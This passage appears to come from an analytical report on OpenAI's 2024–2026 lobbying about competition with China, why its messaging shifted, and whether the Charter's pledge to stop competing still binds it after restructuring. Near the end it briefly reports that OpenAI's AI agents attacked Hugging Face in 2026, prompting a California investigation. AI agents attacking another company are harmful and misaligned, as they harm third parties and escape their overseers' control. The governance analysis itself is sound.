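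Lehane asked the government to monitor the litigation and intervene where "pro-innovation principles" were at risk. He also wanted it to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their copyright rules on American companies. He criticised the European Union for letting copyright owners exclude their works from AI training, and the British government for considering something similar.

### Power plants and federal customers

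Lehane wrote that the United States had to build enough infrastructure to compete with China's "commandeered resources". New transmission lines could take ten years or more, so he proposed a National Transmission Highway Act modelled on the 1956 law that created the interstate highways. Some projects might receive a "national security waiver" from environmental review because of the global competition. The government could also speed the delivery of gas turbines and transformers to data centres by using the Defense Production Act, which allows it to put certain orders at the front of a manufacturer's queue. To bring in capital, he supported tax credits, loans and government commitments to buy computing power.

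OpenAI had a stake in these proposals. In January it had joined the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank in announcing Stargate, a $500 billion programme of American data centres.

The last group of proposals would have made the government a bigger customer for AI. Lehane wrote that China had ambitious targets for using AI in its administration, security services and military, while American civil servants could hardly use it. Federal security approval for a cloud product took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in the private sector. He wanted a faster route for companies that met certain criteria, which could include being incorporated in the United States and having developed a model that ranked in the top 20 on a recognised test. OpenAI would easily have met both, but a small American firm that built its product on another company's model might not have.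 Lehane also called on the government to pay for models trained on classified data, which might have no commercial market, and to grant AI laboratories security clearances more quickly.

### Altman before the Senate

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. The committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race", according to the official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Cruz favoured regulating AI as lightly as Congress had regulated the internet in the 1990s, and welcomed Trump's plan to rescind the diffusion rule, whose tiers OpenAI had wanted to keep.

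Altman (2025) did not name China in his prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman*. He wrote that the future could be "almost unimaginably bright", provided that an American-led version of AI prevailed over an authoritarian one. He wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. But he called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that could tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. This is looser than the Charter's definition, which requires AGI to outperform people.

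He told the committee about a new programme, OpenAI for Countries, through which the company would help other governments build data centres if they also invested in Stargate. In a paper on its security, OpenAI listed three principles for the programme: extend "our technology leadership", build a coalition for American-made democratic AI, and keep the most advanced AI infrastructure in America. "Our" could refer to the company or the country.

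Answering senators' questions, Altman asked for quicker permits for electricity, legal clarity about AI training, and a welcome for highly skilled researchers from abroad. He accepted that there would be rules and that AI needed "some guardrails". But when Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set standards, the other three witnesses said yes and Altman replied, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful."

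According to Fortune (2025), Altman stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI, and the senators were largely friendly. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, wrote that some industry leaders, including Altman, argued more forcefully against regulation at the session than they had before, and called this a notable shift in posture.

### The electricity letter of October 2025

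By the autumn OpenAI had narrowed its argument about China to electricity. On 27 October Lehane (2025) wrote to Michael Kratsios, the head of the same White House office, that a shortage of power threatened America's lead. China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. One gigawatt is roughly enough to power a small American city. Lehane called the difference the "electron gap" and asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year.

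China added about eight times as much as the United States, an amount equal to more than a third of existing American capacity (1,251 gigawatts). But Lehane's percentages are confusing. He wrote that China accounted for more than half of global electricity growth and the United States for 51 gigawatts, "or 12%". In a paper published the month before, OpenAI (2025) also gave 12% as the American share of global growth. If 51 gigawatts were 12% of the world's new capacity, the world would have added only 425 gigawatts, less than China added alone. OpenAI may have mixed figures for capacity with figures for electricity generated or consumed, or 12% may be the American increase divided by the Chinese one.

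Capacity also overstates the gap in usable electricity, because it measures the most a plant can produce at one moment, and most of what China added in 2024 was solar and wind, which run at full output only part of the time. The gap is still large, and OpenAI noted that China had 33 nuclear reactors under construction while the United States had none. Lehane's target would have roughly doubled the capacity the United States added each year, but to less than a quarter of what China added in 2024.

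To reach the target, Lehane proposed faster environmental reviews, grants and loan guarantees for manufacturers, and a strategic reserve of copper, aluminium, rare earths and other materials, partly to reduce dependence on China. He wanted to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. He repeated the request for protection from state safety laws and proposed a "Classified Stargate", a set of secure data centres that private investors would help pay for and the government would use for defence and intelligence.

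### Safety and international rules

OpenAI did ask for help with safety during these months. It wanted the government to share classified information about threats and to help companies test whether their models could assist in cyberattacks or in making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In October 2025 Lehane called for more staff and technical resources for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the administration's new name for the AI Safety Institute. He also sought legal immunity for approved researchers who test whether models can produce child sexual abuse material, since such tests can break the law. These measures would have been useful, but none would have required a company to test a model before releasing it, and OpenAI did not suggest using any of America's lead as a safety margin.

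OpenAI became less interested in international rules. In July 2024 Altman was considering an agency like the IAEA. In January 2025 OpenAI wanted an American-led coalition to work towards "shared safety standards abroad", but presented it as an alternative to international regulations that might make American companies less competitive. Two months later Lehane asked the government to represent those companies' interests in the bodies that set safety standards, and to encourage foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth" policies. By October he wanted the Center to "guard against burdensome international regulations". In the three 2025 papers, Lehane and OpenAI proposed cooperating with allies and partners in competition with China, and did not propose talks with Beijing.

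### What OpenAI stood to gain

Most of what OpenAI requested in the name of competition with China would also have improved its own business, though rarely its business alone.

| Request | Likely benefit to OpenAI | Others affected |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from state laws | Fewer legal duties and less risk of liability | Other frontier developers would gain; states would lose control over safety rules |
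| Easier exports to allies, bans on Chinese equipment | More foreign customers and weaker Chinese competition | American chip makers would gain |
| Fair use for AI training | Lower licensing costs and a stronger position in court | Authors and publishers would lose income |
| Faster permits, tax credits and federal backstops | Cheaper and quicker construction of Stargate | Construction workers would gain; taxpayers would bear some of the risk |
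| Faster federal purchasing | More government contracts, sooner | Other large AI developers would gain |
| Computing power for public universities | None directly, since AI companies would supply it | Universities and their students would gain |

Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said in July 2024 that Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion", according to GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*. Bade added that every emerging technology industry claims to be essential to American power and therefore deserving of subsidy. The article also quoted Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, months before Lehane presented copyright as a question of national security. She wrote that Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from companies like OpenAI, but not about those companies "stealing training data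 from the people who created it".

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require safe AI, was harsher. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, but called these measures insufficient. In October, the group wrote in *Sam Altman’s Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) that his agenda had centred on his opinion that the government should give him more money, and that it contained no concrete safety proposals. This criticism is fair if safety means testing or restricting dangerous models, since Altman named two possible international bodies without settling what rules either would enforce. It is less fair to his security proposals, because a dangerous model becomes more dangerous if someone steals it.

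When the Economic Blueprint appeared, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI advocates for more funding and ‘AI economic zones’ to drive innovation* (2025) observed that the company seemed to be trying to create a sense of urgency about funding. In an article about the March submission, which OccupySF reposted, the investigative news outlet The Intercept objected that OpenAI never tried to reconcile its support for American security with its claim to work for the whole planet, and compared the proposed division of countries to the Cold War.

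OpenAI answered that what helped the company would also help the country. Lehane told Fox News that many of the Blueprint's policies served to preserve an American lead that "is not guaranteed". In the October letter, he wrote that building data centres would spread the benefits of AI from the start, through jobs and new industry, and that OpenAI wanted to add more to local power supplies than it used. Altman had told Axios that the issue mattered far more to the United States than to either party.

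A policy that benefits OpenAI may also be one the country needs. Some of the company's proposals, such as restricting chip sales to China or building power lines more quickly, would have made sense even if OpenAI had not existed. The case for federal backstops depends on whether private investors would have paid for the data centres anyway, and the case for fair use depends on how much weaker American models would be without it. OpenAI had a financial interest in both questions and gave the White House very little evidence on either.

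## Why did the message change?

In June 2023 Altman told a conference in Beijing that he wanted American and Chinese researchers to work together on AI safety. Thirteen months later he called in the *Washington Post* for an American-led coalition to keep authoritarian governments from taking the lead. He did not present the article as a change of mind, and he recalled in it his earlier idea of an international agency, so the reasons for the new emphasis have to be inferred partly from the timing of events around it.

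### OpenAI's position in 2023

OpenAI still cited its pledge in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out. It listed the pledge, the profit cap and the nonprofit's control as parts of a structure that would align its incentives with a good outcome. It described the pledge as a clause about assisting other organisations "to advance safety instead of racing with them" late in AGI development. In the Charter, OpenAI had promised to assist the leading project in general, which could include helping it reach AGI faster. The 2023 description covers only help with safety, which suits the pledge's purpose better but promises less.

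OpenAI also discussed limits for the whole field. It thought developers should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and might one day need an outside review before they began training one. The most advanced developers might agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models. OpenAI thought coordination "to slow down at critical junctures" would probably be important even if researchers had solved the technical problems, because society would need time to adapt.

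In the same document, OpenAI warned that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals could do grievous harm to the world, and that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead could do that too". Altman's 2024 article centred on the second danger, which OpenAI had given only half a sentence in 2023.

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever went further on 22 May in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that within ten years AI could conceivably exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, and suggested that governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or that the developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year.

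A new organisation similar to the IAEA would back up such an agreement. It would have authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict releases. Tracking computing power and electricity would help it find these projects. Companies could begin with some of these measures voluntarily, and individual countries could then adopt them. Smaller models would stay exempt from licences and audits.

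A limit on frontier growth lets competitors catch up with the leader, a problem that Altman and his colleagues did not discuss. Suppose the best model scores 100 and may improve by 10 points a year, while a competitor's model scores 90 and improves by 20 points a year because the limit does not apply below the frontier. After one year both score 110, and the leader has lost its lead by keeping the agreement. From then on, the limit restrains the competitor only if the competitor has also signed. American companies would give up their lead if they accepted such a limit and Chinese companies did not, so the proposal needed China to take part, although it named no country.

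The three also explained that they did not propose stopping because the benefits were too large, the cost of building superintelligence fell every year, and the number of developers was "rapidly increasing", so stopping would require something like global surveillance. They did not mention OpenAI's pledge, but the growing number of developers also made it less useful, since one company's withdrawal adds little to the leader's safety margin when others are close behind. A limit that binds everyone addresses that problem better.

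OpenAI was already speaking of American leadership that spring. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, written for a hearing on 16 May, Altman (2023) promised to work with policymakers "to maintain U.S. leadership in key areas of AI". According to Fox News, he told the senators that American leadership was "critical" because powerful AI must be developed with democratic values in mind. But he also asked the government to consider licensing or registering models above a capability threshold. He told the committee that the United States should lead on regulation but would still need something global, again citing the IAEA. He thought the United States could use its influence over the chip supply to bring other countries into a common system.

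Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry who testified beside Altman, remarked that Altman had not told the committee his worst fear. According to the hearing transcript, Altman replied that his worst fear was that "the field, the technology, the industry" would cause significant harm to the world. He did not mention a foreign government.

### What Altman said in Beijing

Altman spoke by video link on 10 June 2023 to a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Zheng's Bloomberg report, *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*, described the academy as a nonprofit supported by China's science ministry and Beijing's local government. Altman said that China had "some of the best AI talent in the world" and that aligning advanced AI required the best minds from everywhere.

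The fullest quotations come from Global Times (2023), a Chinese state-run newspaper. It reports Altman saying that great powers "may have their share of differences" but had found ways to cooperate on what mattered even in the most difficult times. He saw "great potential" for researchers in the United States, China and elsewhere to work together. He called for international cooperation that would build trust "in a verifiable way", said he did not expect this to be easy, and again referred to the IAEA.

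A state newspaper had reason to emphasize an American executive's praise of China, but Bloomberg's account supports the main points, as does a third report, Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023). Synced reported that Altman proposed writing international standards through an inclusive process and wanted researchers to share technical advances in safety while respecting intellectual property. Zheng also reported that Altman said OpenAI planned to open-source more of its models, publishing them for others to use, though he gave no date and named no model. Chinese laboratories could have used these models too. None of these reports mentions an offer by Altman to help a Chinese laboratory build AGI, which the pledge might in principle have required.

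The rivalry between the United States and China was already well known at the time. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and in Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023), a Chinese researcher said geopolitical tensions would make international rules hard to agree on. ChatGPT was not available in China, so OpenAI had no Chinese customers to please. Altman was on a tour to promote AI governance, but he did not welcome every rule. In London a few weeks earlier, he had said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it adopted a proposed law that would hold companies accountable for how people used their systems.

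Altman's audience also affected what he emphasised. He told senators in Washington that American leadership was critical, and 25 days later he told researchers in Beijing that great powers could cooperate. Comparing the Beijing speech with the *Washington Post* article therefore exaggerates the change. It is fairer to compare his Senate appearances in May 2023 and May 2025. He supported American leadership at both, and his opinion of regulation changed far more. In 2023 he wanted the government to consider licences for powerful models, but in 2025 he said that requiring its prior approval would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025).

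### What the dates rule out

| Date | Event | Distance from Altman's article |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days | Eight months before |
| May 2024 | Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led research on controlling superintelligence, resign | Two months before |
| 25 July 2024 | Altman's article appears in the *Washington Post* | |
| 5 November 2024 | Donald Trump wins the presidential election | Three months after |
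| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, and Trump takes office | Six months after |

DeepSeek's R1 model changed how OpenAI argued, but it cannot have started the argument, since it came a week after even the Economic Blueprint. Altman first responded, on 27 January 2025, as a businessman with a new competitor. He called R1 an "impressive model" and promised that OpenAI would "deliver much better models", according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). He also found the competition "invigorating" and said OpenAI would bring forward some releases, as The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* reported.

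Six weeks later Lehane cited the same model to the White House as evidence that America's lead was small and shrinking. MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025) summarised the submission as urging the government to consider a ban on Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. OpenAI had warned before R1 about what an authoritarian country might do if it caught up, and now it could name DeepSeek as a company that nearly had.

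But R1 also weakened OpenAI's claim that spending on infrastructure would decide the contest. DeepSeek had built the model cheaply, and share prices fell because investors began to doubt that better AI required ever more computing power. If they were right, the United States had less need of the data centres that OpenAI wanted help to build. Altman replied that "more compute is more important now than ever before". Although R1 strengthened OpenAI's claim that China was close, it cannot by itself explain why the company kept asking for infrastructure.

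Trump's election cannot have started the argument either. Altman had told Axios before the vote that he would work with whoever won, and competition with China was already official policy under Joe Biden, whose administration imposed the 2022 chip restrictions. Altman adapted quickly after the election. *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China* (Pringle, 2024) reported his support on 3 December, and the next spring Lehane opened OpenAI's submission by quoting Trump's order.

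The new administration probably had its greatest effect on what OpenAI said about regulation. In 2023 Altman had proposed a new federal agency to license and audit models, as Fortune recalled when he returned to the Senate. By 2025 he was speaking to a Republican committee chairman who wanted light regulation and an administration that wanted American dominance. Even on regulation, the election only sped up a change already under way. In July 2024, GZERO Media had noticed an undertone in Altman's article that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

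### The people who left

The departures fit the timing of the change better. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said that he had not been consistently candid with it. After his return, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, left the board, and Sutskever lost his seat. Altman and his co-authors, including Sutskever, had thanked Toner in *Governance of superintelligence* six months before the dismissal. Sutskever resigned from the company in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

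On 22 July, three days before Altman's article, several senators wrote to him after press reports about OpenAI's safety and employment practices (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). They asked how the company was dealing with safety concerns and whether it was keeping its public commitments. Altman may have written about China to change the subject, but the only evidence for that is the closeness of the dates. The senators had themselves described safe AI as vital to America's economic competitiveness.

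Leike complained about products and resources, and did not accuse OpenAI of adopting a new position on China. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher whom Altman and his co-authors had also thanked in 2023, came closest to doing so among former employees. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that encouraging a zero-sum contest between democratic and autocratic countries made developers more likely to neglect safety and security. This is good evidence that someone inside OpenAI disagreed with the argument. But Brundage was still at the company when Altman's article appeared, so his departure cannot have made its publication possible.

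Not everyone who left the safety teams wanted to cooperate with China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed from Leike's team in April 2024, published an essay called *Situational Awareness* that June, a month before Altman's article. He argued that the United States had to stay well ahead of China, partly because the lead would give it time to make superintelligence safe. He was more worried about Chinese espionage than OpenAI's managers were, and said this contributed to his dismissal.

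The history of the pledge also counts against this explanation. Amodei, who had argued for the pledge according to his notes, left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and the company still cited it more than two years later. Two of the three people who signed *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman and Brockman, stayed. The departures probably removed colleagues who would have objected to the new emphasis or insisted on mentioning the old commitments, but they do not explain why Altman wanted to write about China.

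### Money and computing power

OpenAI needed money long before it made its argument about China. In his 2023 testimony, Altman said that Microsoft's latest investment provided "necessary capital and advanced supercomputing infrastructure", and he also proposed licences for powerful models. OpenAI's need for billions of dollars evidently did not stop it from asking for regulation.

By 2024, however, OpenAI needed things that Microsoft could not supply. An investor can pay for chips and buildings, but it cannot approve a transmission line, shorten an environmental review or decide which countries may buy American chips. Altman discussed several of these government powers in his article and wrote that infrastructure "is destiny when it comes to AI". This explanation therefore fits both the start of the campaign and its later growth, when the requests became steadily more detailed.

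If OpenAI's needs drove the argument, the company should have mentioned China most when it wanted something, and to a large extent it did. It did not name China in October 2024, when it welcomed Biden's memorandum and asked for no money, but it presented China as the rival a month later, when the subject was investment. The pattern has exceptions, such as Altman's prepared statement for a Senate hearing in May 2025, which asked for faster permits without naming China. Other AI companies also wanted government help. According to PBS, all four executives at that hearing urged the senators to make AI projects and fundraising easier.

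OpenAI seldom used the danger from China to argue for measures that would burden the company. Better security for data centres would be expensive, but it would protect the company's most valuable property. Keeping American AI out of China would have little effect on OpenAI's business, since it did not offer ChatGPT there. Compulsory testing would have been a greater burden. A government afraid of a close race might well want such tests to find out whether its companies' models were safe from theft or sabotage, but OpenAI preferred voluntary arrangements.

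This is evidence that self-interest influenced which policies OpenAI proposed in response to the threat. It does not show that the company invented the threat, because OpenAI had warned of an autocratic lead in February 2023, when it was not asking for power plants. OpenAI's stated reason is that America needs the infrastructure because authoritarian governments might otherwise win. Self-interest and this concern would have produced much the same documents, and OpenAI may have been motivated by both.

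### A sincere change of view

Altman may also have come to think that the most dangerous competitor was a foreign government. But the facts he offered in July 2024 do not explain why he would have reached that conclusion then. In July 2017, China announced its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, and that September Putin made his remark about ruling the world. Both were public before OpenAI published the Charter, and Altman could have mentioned either in Beijing.

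Each generation of models was more capable, so rivals had more to gain by taking or copying them. People in Silicon Valley had begun to talk about losing them to China. Fortune (2024) reported in March that the investor Marc Andreessen thought American AI laboratories were badly protected against espionage and compared the situation to the Soviet theft of atomic secrets. Four months later, Altman put security first among his four recommendations. He could sincerely have become more worried in that time without learning anything new about China's intentions.

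The worry was not necessarily justified. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) called the story of an escalating contest for AGI "powerful, yet misleading", because China's strategy prioritized long-term development. This criticism applies most directly to Lehane's March 2025 submission, which described a contest over AGI. It weakens Altman's article less, because a government does not need AGI to spy on its citizens or build cyberweapons.

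The evidence fits a gradual shift in emphasis better than a reversal. Since at least early 2023, OpenAI had feared that an autocratic country would lead in AI and had supported an American lead, but it had mainly emphasized the dangers of the technology. In 2024 Altman shifted the emphasis to the foreign rival, when the company increasingly needed the government's help and some of the colleagues most concerned with safety had left. He kept international rules as an option and returned to the idea in July 2026, when he proposed a forum under American leadership and argued against letting any single country dominate AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

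The fear that the wrong people would control AGI is older than any of these statements. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever worried about a dictatorship under Hassabis or Musk, who were private individuals running or funding laboratories. OpenAI could at least imagine a rival laboratory that shared its values, and it made the pledge with such a rival in mind. The pledge did not apply to a government that OpenAI considered authoritarian.

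## Does the pledge still bind OpenAI?

OpenAI did not withdraw the pledge when it began to argue for American leadership. On 27 October 2025, the day Lehane wrote to the White House about the "electron gap", OpenAI signed an agreement with California to keep publishing the Charter. Whether anyone could make the company keep the pledge has changed along with its corporate structure.

### The old operating agreement

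OpenAI received nothing in return for its 2018 pledge, so a rival laboratory would have had little basis for a lawsuit, especially since OpenAI had left the specifics to later agreements. The pledge gained legal weight in 2019 through the operating agreement of the new capped-profit company, the contract that set out its purpose and its managers' duties. Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, quoted the agreement as putting the company's duty to the mission and to "the principles advanced in the OpenAI, Inc. Charter" ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

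The nonprofit controlled the company through a separate entity that it owned, so its board could decide directly what the business did.

Together, these arrangements let state governments intervene. An attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, supervises its charities. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general also represents a charity's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity". Because the nonprofit's directors ran the business, an attorney general could have taken them to court for running it against the mission.

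Even then, the pledge would have been hard to enforce. Directors who had honestly concluded that a rival was not close enough to AGI, or not careful enough, would have had a good defence. OpenAI might also have argued that the principle was long-term safety and the pledge was only one way of applying it. The Charter's layout counts against this argument, since OpenAI introduced everything under its four headings with the words "we commit to the following principles".

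The board also had less power in practice than in law. It had full authority when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, partly because of what Toner later called "his resistance of board oversight" in testimony reported by AP (2026). Nearly all of OpenAI's employees supported Altman, and the board agreed to reinstate him. If the board told employees to stop competing with a rival, or to help that rival, it could expect similar resistance.

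### The restructuring proposal and its critics

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation that would run the whole business, while the nonprofit would pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI did not mention the Charter in the proposal. Under Delaware's default rules, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the public benefit it exists to serve against the interests of shareholders and others the company affects, so the mission would no longer have come first.

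Not For Private Gain listed the pledge as one of six safeguards that the restructuring put at risk. One of its organisers, Page Hedley, had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI changed its plan and said the nonprofit would keep control. The campaigners still objected that if the nonprofit dismissed a director for putting profit ahead of the mission, the replacement would have the same legal duty to weigh profit and might make the same choice. Only significant shareholders can sue a Delaware corporation for neglecting its public benefit, and Not For Private Gain wrote that there were no reported cases of such a suit.

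The campaigners asked for the corporation's certificate of incorporation to state that its directors and officers owed their primary duty to the mission and the Charter. They also wanted the nonprofit to have enough power to enforce that duty, or some equally strong alternative.

OpenAI's new plan also removed the cap on investors' profits. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Altman said the cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. The same reasoning weakens the case for the pledge, but Altman did not apply it to the pledge. The campaigners still marked the pledge's future as "unknown".

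Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers answered a separate petition to California's attorney general from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) cites the Charter for its definition of AGI, for the mission and for the statement that OpenAI must be at the "cutting edge", but does not mention the pledge. The lawyers argued that being unable to compete with better-funded companies would compromise OpenAI's ability to ensure beneficial AGI. That argument makes OpenAI's own success close to essential to the mission, a narrower view than the Charter's. The petition concerned charitable assets, so the lawyers did not need to discuss the pledge, and their silence is weak evidence that OpenAI had given it up.

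### What California and Delaware required

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring. The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed requires the new public benefit corporation (PBC) to publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Delaware announced its decision on 28 October. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists "the PBC using the principles in the 'OpenAI Charter'" to carry out the mission among the commitments Delaware had secured.

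The difference in wording could matter in a dispute. California's sentence mainly requires OpenAI to publish the Charter, and it mentions using the principles only in a clause describing the document. OpenAI could therefore argue that it promised California only to keep the Charter on its website. Delaware's sentence makes using the principles part of the commitment. But that sentence comes from a press release, and Not For Private Gain cites both Delaware's formal statement and California's agreement for the phrase "the principles the PBC will use". The two obligations may therefore be more alike than the press release suggests.

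California's agreement and Delaware's announcement cover the pledge only because it is part of the Charter. Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office, who told the *Financial Times* that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". The campaigners concluded that OpenAI had renewed the pledge. This seems fair, because OpenAI could have tried to negotiate an exception, and by 2025 it had much more to lose from the promise than in 2018.

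### Why the certificate of incorporation matters

A certificate of incorporation is the document founders file with the state to create a company, and it can change the duties directors would otherwise have. OpenAI Group PBC's certificate contains the mission and requires directors to consider only the mission in matters of safety and security. It does not contain the pledge, which is why *Not For Private Gain* says the pledge does not legally bind the corporation.

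Suppose the directors agreed that a careful, like-minded rival was close to AGI. If they treated whether to stop as an ordinary business decision, they would have to weigh the mission against the shareholders' interests. They could still choose to stop, but the Charter would not oblige them to. If they treated it as a safety matter, they could not consider the shareholders' interests at all.

The agreement with California does not settle which rule would apply to a decision to stop competing. It covers safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", including every decision of the nonprofit's safety committee. OpenAI gave a safety reason for the pledge, which supports treating that decision as a safety matter. Directors who wanted to continue could argue that a rival's progress is a commercial question. OpenAI's political work probably falls under the weaker rule, because the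 duty to put the mission first does not explicitly cover lobbying, an omission the campaigners regretted. The directors may therefore weigh shareholders' interests when they decide what OpenAI should tell Washington about China.

The campaigners' conclusion does not mean that OpenAI can ignore the Charter. Its agreement with California covers the nonprofit and its subsidiaries and can end only with both parties' written consent, and disputes under it go to the San Francisco Superior Court. But the agreement gives California a right against OpenAI as a whole, whereas if the certificate contained the pledge, the pledge would be part of the directors' own legal duties whenever they decided whether to keep competing.

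### What the attorneys general could enforce

The attorneys general can enforce the conditions they negotiated and supervise the nonprofit's directors. Their power would depend on what OpenAI did.

| If OpenAI… | Relevant rule | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| removed the Charter from its website | The corporation must publish it | California, in court |
| kept the Charter but deleted the pledge | Unclear, because the agreement has no rule on amending the Charter | California could argue that this broke the agreement |
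| refused to stop when the pledge applied | Nonprofit directors must act in support of the mission | Either attorney general, by challenging the nonprofit's directors |
| prepared to release a model that the safety committee thought dangerous | The committee can halt the release | The committee, or an attorney general if it failed to act for commercial reasons |
| agreed to merge into a rival laboratory | The nonprofit must approve a change of control and give California 21 days' notice | The nonprofit's board, with California reviewing the deal |

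The agreement identifies the Charter "as published at" a web address. This could mean the text that was online in October 2025, or whatever OpenAI publishes there. Changing the corporation's mission requires the nonprofit's written approval and notice to California, but these requirements do not cover changes to the Charter. OpenAI might therefore be able to delete the pledge without telling the state first. The attorney general could answer that he relied on OpenAI's representations about the Charter, and that a version without one of its central promises is not the document he was shown.

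The pledge itself would be harder to enforce. A court would have to decide whether a rival was value-aligned, safety-conscious and close enough to AGI, and then whether the nonprofit's directors had breached their duties by letting the corporation keep competing. The campaigners think the attorneys general could intervene if the nonprofit appointed or kept directors who undermined the mission. This would be an indirect way to enforce the pledge, and a slow one given that the typical triggering condition covers only the next two years.

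The agreement could also limit the kinds of help OpenAI might give. The nonprofit is entitled to use the corporation's research, models and staff for its mission without paying, and if the two disagree about what it needs, the nonprofit's judgement prevails. In principle, the nonprofit could use these resources for safety research that benefits a rival. But access to research and intellectual property must be arranged to preserve their value, and giving a competitor the weights of OpenAI's best model would probably not preserve it.

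Both attorneys general said they would monitor OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available every six months. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the agreement's first year, California announced an investigation in September 2026 after a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California is evidently willing to investigate OpenAI over safety, but it is easier to investigate an attack than to challenge a forecast about a competitor.

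### What the safety committee can halt

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk before releasing a model and can halt the release. It can do so even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The corporation must also give the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.

Halting a release would not take a company out of the race, because it could still use the model privately for research or train a better one. The approval right might extend to training, because the committee oversees safety practices in both the development and the deployment of models. A board document of September 2024 describes the committee's powers more fully, but OpenAI had not published it when the campaigners reviewed the restructuring. The committee might therefore be able to carry out some of the "stop" in stop-and-assist,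 but the agreement does not give it power to order the corporation to assist anyone.

The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, can attend meetings of the corporation's board but cannot sit on it. By October 2026 he and Paul Christiano were the only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors who did not serve on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September, about six weeks before California's deadline for adding a second nonprofit-only director. Directors who serve on both boards must receive annual training in their separate duties. The training may help them recognise a conflict, but they would still have to decide, as directors of the nonprofit, whether to overrule a policy they had supported as directors of the corporation.

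The nonprofit has a financial interest in OpenAI's success. It received shares then worth about $130 billion, or 26% of the corporation, and the right to more if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaigners worried that this would make the nonprofit favour speed when caution would serve the public better. It would also give the nonprofit a reason not to stop competing. If OpenAI helped another company reach AGI first, the nonprofit's shares might lose much of their value, leaving it less money for its plans to fund medical research and make society more resilient to AI. The nonprofit also had a financial interest under the old structure, since it was to receive all profits above the cap, but its duty to the mission then took precedence in every decision, not only those about safety.

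### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 Altman published *Our principles*, which has five headings: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not contain the pledge or refer to the Charter. Some reporters took it as a replacement for the Charter. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) called it an update and wrote that OpenAI "will no longer step aside".

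This was premature, because on 24 June, two months later, the Charter page still contained the pledge with its wording unchanged. OpenAI still introduced the Charter as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". But on 3 June, in its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "five core principles" guided its work, and linked to Altman's text. From 3 to 24 June at least, the company was using two statements of its principles, and only the older one, the Charter, contained a promise to stop competing.

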